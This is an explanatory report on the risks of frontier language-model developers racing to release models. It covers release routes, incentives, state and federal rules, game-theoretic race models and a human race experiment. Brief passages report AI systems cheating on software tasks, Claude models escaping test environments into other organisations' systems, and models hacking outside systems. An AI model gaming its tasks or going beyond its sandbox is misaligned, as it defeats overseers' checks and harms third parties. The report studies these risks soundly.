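# Near-term risks and benefits of rapid language model releases by competing developers

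## How language models are released and who is competing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output by predicting what comes next, after training on a very large body of writing. OpenAI made the technology familiar when it put ChatGPT online in November 2022. Several companies now compete to build the most capable models, and they often release new ones within days or weeks of one another. Launching ahead of rivals can win a company customers, but safety testing and fixing the problems it finds take time. People disagree about whether rapid releases bring more harm, more benefit, or some of each in the months and first few years after a launch. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

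### From training to launch

Developers train a language model in two stages. They first run a training algorithm on huge quantities of text, adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example conversations and graded answers until it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This refusal training is a safeguard, a measure that prevents or detects harmful use or behaviour. Another safeguard is a filter that screens conversations for signs of misuse.

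A developer's own staff usually get a new model first, and use it to write code or do research. Pre-release testing happens around the same time. Testers check whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether its safeguards hold when people try to get round them, and whether it deceives its users. Many large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. They also have outside evaluators do some of the testing. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

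Executives then decide whether to launch, when, to whom and with which safeguards. At launch, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. These stages overlap considerably. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes tests that run throughout training and continue after deployment, along with continuous monitoring of how people use the model. Developers also patch a released model's safeguards, adjust its behaviour and replace it with revised versions, so "a release" may mean an entirely new model or a modest update to an old one.

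### Routes to the public, and which ones a developer can undo

A developer can put a finished model into other people's hands in four ways:

- A chat product, such as ChatGPT, is a website or app where members of the public type their requests.
- A programming interface (an API) lets other companies' software send requests to the model, which then does its work inside products that carry other names.
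- Publishing a model's weights makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.
- A restricted release gives the model only to selected users, either for good or as a first step before wider access.

Companies mix these routes. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but supplied Mythos, a version of the same model without the safeguards, only to trusted organisations. Later that month, according to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners before releasing it more widely.

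Where a model runs matters most for risk. A model offered through a chat product or programming interface runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026 after a government order. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model, because the developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Copies will keep running whatever the developer later discovers. A release restricted to selected users is as easy to reverse as any other hosted model, provided those users never receive the weights.

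Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Switching off a model does not undo what people have done with it, and rivals can learn from its answers while it is available. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges with the model.

### The competitors and what they gain by shipping first

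As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the most capable models in general use. They compete with Meta and with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. All five offer free or paid access to hosted models. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others publish the weights of many of their models. This puts pressure on the American companies, because customers who can download a good model have less reason to keep paying for a slightly better one.

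Open-weight models can be cheaper to run, so developers of hosted models have to keep improving them to stop customers from leaving. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) lists this threat among developers' incentives. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over the next five years, and that money has to be earned back.

Investors add to the pressure to release new models. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and they need to keep releasing better models to justify the price. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also warned investors in the same draft that the technology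 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Talent is the third possible reward for releasing models quickly, though the evidence for it is thinner. Researchers presumably want to work where the best models are. Shares in Google's parent company fell in mid-2026 after well-known researchers announced that they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors evidently care where such people work. No one knows whether launching models a few weeks earlier would have kept them.

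### The case for frequent releases and the case against haste

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and bases it on a view of how AI progresses. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the work people do, to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to treat each early system with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant, and in 2019 OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If so, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Users try things that no tester thought of, and the developer sees what goes wrong and builds new tests and safeguards. Schools, employers and governments can meanwhile adjust to a modest change instead of a huge one, and people get the benefits sooner.

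A defender can also argue that withholding a model from the public does not stop the developer from building a stronger one, and that it widens the gap between what the company has built and what the public has seen, making the eventual launch a bigger shock. OpenAI also accepts that some future models may be fit only for trusted users or controlled settings, and that anyone who shares weights should first consider how a malicious party could modify them.

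The case against rapid releases begins with developers' weak incentive to test for longer. A developer that tests for an extra month alone loses customers because of the delay, while much of the benefit of finding a fault goes to other people. Its rivals face the same choice, and each might prefer that all companies tested for longer but still cut its own testing because it cannot count on the others. Good intentions do not remove the problem. Even Dario Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, runs one of the competing companies.

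Critics also question whether the conditions for learning from releases are met. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher, told Fortune (2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned in the same article that a gradual rollout may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

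Some steps since then have been large. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, Fable 5 completed 16.1% to a professional standard, about double the score of the next-best model. The best score the previous October was 2.5%. One benchmark cannot measure how much a model disrupts society, but these results fit poorly with the idea that models improve in small steps.

If a company releases a new model before it has worked out how people misused the last one, its findings will be about a model it has already replaced. Releasing a model, monitoring its use and fixing problems also works only if someone can make the fixes. The developer of a hosted model often can, but a developer that publishes weights can only release a better version and hope people switch.

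The two camps agree more than they seem to, since both accept that testing misses things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cites, in support of iterative deployment, an episode in which limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, though staff use is a far smaller exposure than a public launch. The camps disagree about how big the steps are, how long the developer has between them, and how much damage a fault can do before someone fixes it.

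### The rules that bear on a launch

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must publish a transparency report at or before the launch of any new or substantially modified model (The National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

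New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same size thresholds as California's law and requires a similar report before launch, which can be a system card if it contains the required information. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the main differences are that developers get 72 hours to report an incident and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Like California's law, the act also covers internal use, which a report at launch would miss. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

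Neither state law sets a minimum testing period or requires an outside evaluator. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators removed the evaluator requirement from drafts of both bills, leaving developers to disclose whether they used one.

In the European Union, developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, developers should adopt a safety framework, assess risks, take measures against them, and report incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

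American federal policy relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered". Developers of covered models may, but need not, give the government access for up to 30 days before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, a law firm). Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), writing for a coalition of advocates, asked the president to publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers. Conner calls the arrangement de facto licensing. That description is partly justified, because OpenAI had already staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 in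 June at the government's request.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of it. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet both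 deadlines and still launch several models before an auditor reports any findings.

### Three questions that people run together

Concluding from "models come out quickly" that "competition is making AI dangerous" involves three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Arguments about the AI race tend not to separate them.

Launch dates can show how often developers release models, although the answer depends on whether updates and restricted releases are counted. They don't show how long each model was tested. A company with several teams could launch a model every month and still test each one for six months, while a company that launches once a year could do all its testing in the week before launch.

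Competition is not the only possible reason for rapid releases. Developers now have more computing power and AI tools that write much of their code, and they can often improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. A company with no rivals might also use these advantages to launch more often. To show that competition is responsible, one needs evidence of what would have happened under a slower or less competitive release. Useful evidence would include a launch date that moved after a rival's announcement, or internal documents that explain why a developer skipped a test. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is consistent with competitive pressure, but it does not establish that fear of rivals was the motive.

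A fault found after a quick launch might also have survived longer testing. Delaying a release has drawbacks too if the new model is safer or more useful than the one people keep using in the meantime. Some harm also happens before launch. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. A later release date would not, by itself, have prevented any of them.

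## What formal models of a race predict

Researchers use mathematical models to study how competition affects AI companies because they can't observe whether a company without rivals would have launched its models more slowly in 2026. The modeller specifies what each firm wants and what it can do, works out what the firms would choose, then removes a rival or adds a rule and compares the results. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and nobody has fitted the models below to records of actual launches. Most of the models also describe how fast firms develop one very powerful system rather than how often they release products. They are most useful for showing which assumptions make competition dangerous.

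### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of an AI race that can be solved by hand. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so any increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

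Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity can reasonably be read as the share of the market the loser forfeits.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford, because its expected payoff from winning is s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from overtaking is s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

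s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety to the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, since it never needs more than 1 and can go no higher than Δ/e without provoking the runner-up. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Neither team can then gain by changing its choice alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. The runner-up would then get 0.3 from holding back (half of 0.6) and at most 0.3 from overtaking (0.6 − 0.3). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the runner-up would overtake, because it could get almost 0.5 by doing so and only 0.4 by holding back.

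In the same formula, sharing the prize can lower effective enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms value those donations as much as winning the money themselves, a pledge of half the prize cuts effective enmity from 1 to 0.5, and the leader in the example becomes twice as safe. If they consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity is 0.625 and the leader's safety rises only to 0.48.

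### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Suppose instead that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the reduction raises the chance of disaster by ε. With two teams, enmity e = 1 and maximum capability µ = 2, the expected gain is at most ε/2 and the expected loss is ε/2, so neither team reduces safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

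Now let both teams see the capabilities. In three quarters of the possible pairings the leader is ahead by less than 1, and its safety falls to the size of its lead. In the remaining quarter it can afford full safety, but it was fully safe before. News of a close race raises the risk, while news of a large lead cannot push the risk below zero, so the average goes up. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2:

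| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, the race is dangerous even when no team knows its own or others' capabilities, and more information adds little to the danger. Although information usually makes the race more dangerous, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and skipping precautions matters much more than skill.

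### Two reasons to hurry

The 2013 model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how much time a race saves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race over calendar time. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that finishes early has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

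If one of the three labs arrives a month later, its expected payoff falls by 0.25% because the money comes later and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the prize. The lab weighs this 2.75% loss against the fall in catastrophe risk, but it counts only a third of that fall because the other two thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals. It therefore accepts the delay only if the month reduces total hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3% (for small risks, roughly 8 percentage points of probability). If a rule slowed all three labs equally, their odds of winning would stay the same and the whole benefit would count, so a reduction of 0.25% would justify the same delay.

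Gan calls the uncounted part the hazard externality and the fight for the prize the contest. Removing them one at a time gives the following results (the 37 months comes from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates):

| Case | Research share of computing power | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
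| Arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The top row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend 50% on research. The exercise therefore gives no evidence that real labs race this hard, but it does show that if they do, under these assumptions, impatience and ignored hazard can't fully explain why.

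The contest's share of the blame is also less settled than the table suggests. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second, after correcting labs' neglect of part of the hazard, closes only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every gain from speed. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share, averaged over the two orders, drops from 65% to 44%. The common rule is also extreme, because it requires a delay of more than four years, which almost no one would accept. If delay is capped at 12 months, the best rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

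In this model, a one-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to about 35%. That small gain is enough to sustain the race because each lab weighs it against only a fraction of the danger.

One lab's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the coordinated level, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Extra safety work on its own also has a limited effect. When every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs race faster in response, and the risk is still 54%. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

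If every lab published all its capability research at once, the race would end because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's work would shift the arrival date and the risk for all labs together, so each would weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience, as the common rule does. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, labs publish with a delay and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read the results too. Releasing an open-weight model falls well short of the ideal, because the developer has already had its head start and the weights don't reveal how it made them.

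### What another competitor adds

In the 2013 model, extra teams always raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability or when every team knows them all. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions does. In that case only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

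*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it, is more likely to cause a catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

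Whether giving each firm more resources is dangerous depends on the same threshold. More resources always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but with few competitors they can also make it safer, because firms can devote resources to both safety and speed. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few competitors.

Gan keeps each lab's computing power the same as rivals join. With two labs, each spends 11% of its computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each spends 50% and the chance is 75%. With four, each spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. A lab with no rivals would have nobody to beat and would take all of the hazard into account, so it would move at the pace of the common rule and face a risk of about 6%. Most of the increase in risk therefore comes with the second lab. These figures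 assume that adding labs does not change the total danger at a given speed. If each extra lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

The models differ on whether one firm's caution leads its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because rivals should slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small change by either slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is relative to what every surviving lab keeps. Anyone who argues that unilateral caution is pointless, or that it will spread, is therefore making an assumption about the relative size of that prize.

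### When rivals would slow down without a rule

Firms in these races make their choices only once. Real firms watch each other and adjust, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether that is enough to slow them down. In their model, each of two firms can change its speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

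A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks them at rate β. Firms that race progress at speed 1, and firms that keep pace with safety progress at speed g. One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. If both firms keep pace with safety, profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the firms risk a disaster. Both firms are better off racing if the hazard of disaster is below 0.5, the difference between the two growth rates.

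A firm facing a rival that will race whatever happens has a harder choice. Slowing from 1 to 0.5 costs it 2 × 0.5 = 1 in profit growth, because it gives up its own progress while its rival keeps going. It needs a hazard above 1 before slowing down alone makes sense. This gives three cases:

- Below 0.5, the firms race, and no equilibrium of the main type the authors study keeps them permanently at the pace of safety.
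- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing can both sustain themselves, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In the middle case, both firms would prefer to pace but may still end up racing, which makes it the most interesting case for policy. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a committed racer earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. That difference of about 1.5% can keep the race going even if neither firm is reckless.

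Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only at launch. A firm can then race in secret, and the longer it can hide its progress, the larger its lead when its rival finds out. In the middle range of hazards, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay in discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal models.

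This finding differs from the 2013 result because developers use the information differently. Teams that choose their level of safety once can use knowledge of a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms that keep adjusting can use it to notice when a rival speeds up and respond. A developer that delays its launches but keeps building in private may therefore make the race worse, because its rivals have to guess what it has.

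### Learning by waiting and learning from use

In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, waiting helps only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. When Gan sets safety learning to zero, neither racing nor the common rule leads to any slowdown. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a two-player model that its author relates to the race between the United States and China, likewise takes the rate of safety learning as given rather than explaining where the learning comes from.

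In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a new technology's risks over time. The technology grows faster than the old one and can spread through every sector of the economy, but it may be very harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that one is coming. If they start at 50%, and a coming disaster would arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, five years without one lower their estimate to about 27%.

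A planner who wants the best outcome for society should adopt the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the size of the damage. Adoption is therefore gradual, starting with the least dangerous uses and usually speeding up later. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's power, faster technical progress eventually calls for slower adoption. Private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and they may start in the wrong sectors. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

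*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption and gets a different answer. In its model, harms come to light only when people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely that someone will notice them. The model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and does damage d if the technology proves harmful.

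Take b = 1, d = 3, and a planner who values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, it makes sense to adopt only if the chance of harm is below one in three. Suppose the chance is 40%. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it reveals the truth. If the technology is harmful the planner withdraws it, and otherwise everyone enjoys it for another period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average. The total is 0.34, so adopting at once is right even for a pessimist. With these numbers it stays right until the chance of harm reaches about 49%. (The 2024 draft prints the general formula for this cutoff with a minus sign where its own payoffs give a plus.)

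That argument depends on being able to withdraw the technology. If first-period use is permanent, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 25% should limit initial adoption to about 78% of the full level, whereas full adoption would be best if it could be undone. This applies fairly directly to AI releases, where the case for early use is stronger for hosted models than for open-weight ones, which nobody can recall.

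The value of delaying a release depends on how much a laboratory can find out before launch. If testers can discover most harms, Acemoglu and Lensman describe the situation better and delay is valuable. If harms emerge only when millions of people use a language model in ways nobody planned, longer testing mostly postpones their discovery. Each case probably applies to some harms. Testers can measure whether a language model helps with a known kind of cyberattack, but they can hardly observe how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely user.

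In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that taxing expected harm works less well, partly because the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs about how risky their own systems are.

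None of this shows that competing firms release at the right speed. The planner in Gans's model counts everyone's benefits and harms and waits for the first period's results before deciding about the second, but a company under pressure from rivals may overlook effects on others and decide without waiting.

### From one catastrophe to everyday faults

Most harms from a language model released this year will be things like bad medical advice, leaked data or help with a scam. These will not end the industry, and the race models need some changes before they can describe them. Bova and colleagues note that the 2013 model can cover lesser disasters if they hurt all firms equally. An accident that led governments to ban the technology would meet that condition. But an ordinary fault hurts the company responsible more than its rivals, which may even gain its customers.

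To add liability to the model, suppose the winner pays a penalty F whenever its system fails, where a successful win is worth 1. The runner-up now expects a payoff of (1 + F)(s − Δ) − F from overtaking and (1 − e)s from holding back, and the leader's safety rises to (F + (1 + F)Δ)/(F + e), again capped at 1. With the earlier lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, a penalty of 0.5 raises safety from 0.3 to 0.63 and lowers the chance of failure from 70% to 37%. If victims hold the company responsible only one time in five, the expected penalty is 0.1 and safety falls back to 0.39.

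Reputation can work in a similar way. Suppose there is no fine, but a failure by the winner gives the runner-up business worth 0.5. The runner-up then has a reason to hold back in case the leader fails, which lets the leader raise its safety to 0.53. This works only if customers notice the failure and can switch developers.

Competition in product markets also has no fixed end. A company that comes second this month can lead the next, which ought to reduce enmity. A developer can often repair a fault in a hosted model, and when it does, the harm from a rushed release is limited to what happens before the repair. That harm may be small if the model flatters users too much and very large if it helps someone commit a crime.

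In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, firms never slow down in low-risk races, because they respond only to dangers that threaten their own profits. If the public bears the harm and the firms do not, racing can be the only stable outcome, however large the total damage.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday faults directly and finds that competition can improve safety. In the model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each business faces penalties or loses reputation when its chatbot makes mistakes, and can spend money to make the chatbot safer. A safer chatbot reduces these losses and attracts customers from rivals. Businesses that coordinated to maximise the industry's profit would not count those customers as a gain, so they would spend less on safety.

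The size of the effect depends on how similar the products are. With three businesses, a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and accident rates that halve when safety data doubles, each business aims for about 29% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profits. Fines for accidents increase investment further. But fiercer competition can reduce investment, because businesses with thinner profits gain less from each improvement.

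Both this result and Gan's depend on firms' incentive to take customers from rivals. That incentive favors speed when the first to arrive wins the market, and safety when buyers or courts punish faults. Frontier developers have a weaker incentive to invest in safety than the travel agencies do, because in Tsoy's main model the developer pays no penalty for accidents. It gains from safety only through the higher fees it can charge for safer language models, and may invest too little because those fees are less than the full benefit to its customers. Tsoy's main model also has only one developer, so its favorable result about competition applies to businesses that build on frontier models and doesn't show how competition among frontier developers affects safety.

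## Race games played by people and by language models

The formal models assume that each firm works out its best move, but people often don't, so researchers have also had people play the race as a game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 players.

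### How the game works

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. After every round, the players saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the game had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last, and the game lasted nine rounds on average.

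The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

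The researchers' formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Player and rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe player, safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe player, unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe player, safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe player, unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, two players who race do far worse than two who play safe. But if one player is certain to race, the other still earns more by racing too, getting 27 points instead of 5 at 60%, and 7 instead of 5 at 90%. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face the same dilemma when the hazard is in the middle range.

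Safe play is also easy to exploit. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe choice in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. So some unsafe play is tempting at every risk level, whatever a player's attitude to danger.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play safe more often under a 90% maximum than under a 60% one. They also expected unsafe play to depend on a person's general taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by asking each participant to pick one of six coin-flip gambles.

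The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time, and the gambles they had picked did not predict how they played.

The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose unsafe 64% of the time. A caption in the paper reverses this difference. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and the links between partners' choices. The groups also played at different times, with the last finishing a year after the first, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a higher maximum made people a little more careful.

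### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest other pattern in the players' 2,888 decisions after the first round was that they were more likely to choose unsafe if a rival had just done so. In the fullest logistic regression, the coefficient on a rival's last move is 0.607, which gives an odds ratio of e^0.607, or about 1.8. The published standard error puts the odds ratio between roughly 1.3 and 2.7. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a rival's safe move, the chance after an unsafe move would be about 65%. These figures are for a player whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average.

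Being behind also affected play, though less clearly than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. After their own unsafe move, however, players who were ahead played slightly more unsafely. A simpler regression that estimated one effect of position for all situations found no clear effect.

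Part of the difficulty is that unsafe play moves players ahead, so those who prefer it tend to become leaders. This can hide a real urge to catch up among the players behind them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning each player's starting position. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, vary starting positions in a laboratory game about research spending, but nobody has yet done so in the AI race game.

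Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than tests of preregistered hypotheses, because researchers choose them after seeing the data. Someone who runs ten independent tests for effects that don't exist has about a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The rival effect has a p-value of 0.002, which would still be significant after a standard correction for 20 tests. The effect of being behind would not be significant after a correction for two tests, since its p-value is 0.048. That p-value rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out what players did in the first round.

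Even the rival effect is smaller (odds ratio 1.3, p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. The effect may be smaller because partners resembled each other for reasons other than copying the last move, or because the baseline includes real influence that built up over several rounds. People probably responded to their rivals, but how strongly is uncertain.

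The researchers also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. It has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that open with either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, unsafe play stays very high until the maximum risk reaches about 60%, then falls almost to zero. People showed no such drop. The model comes closer to their behaviour when success matters little and strategies often change at random. Since the researchers tuned these settings to the data, the fit shows only that copying could have produced the pattern.

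### Language models in the same race

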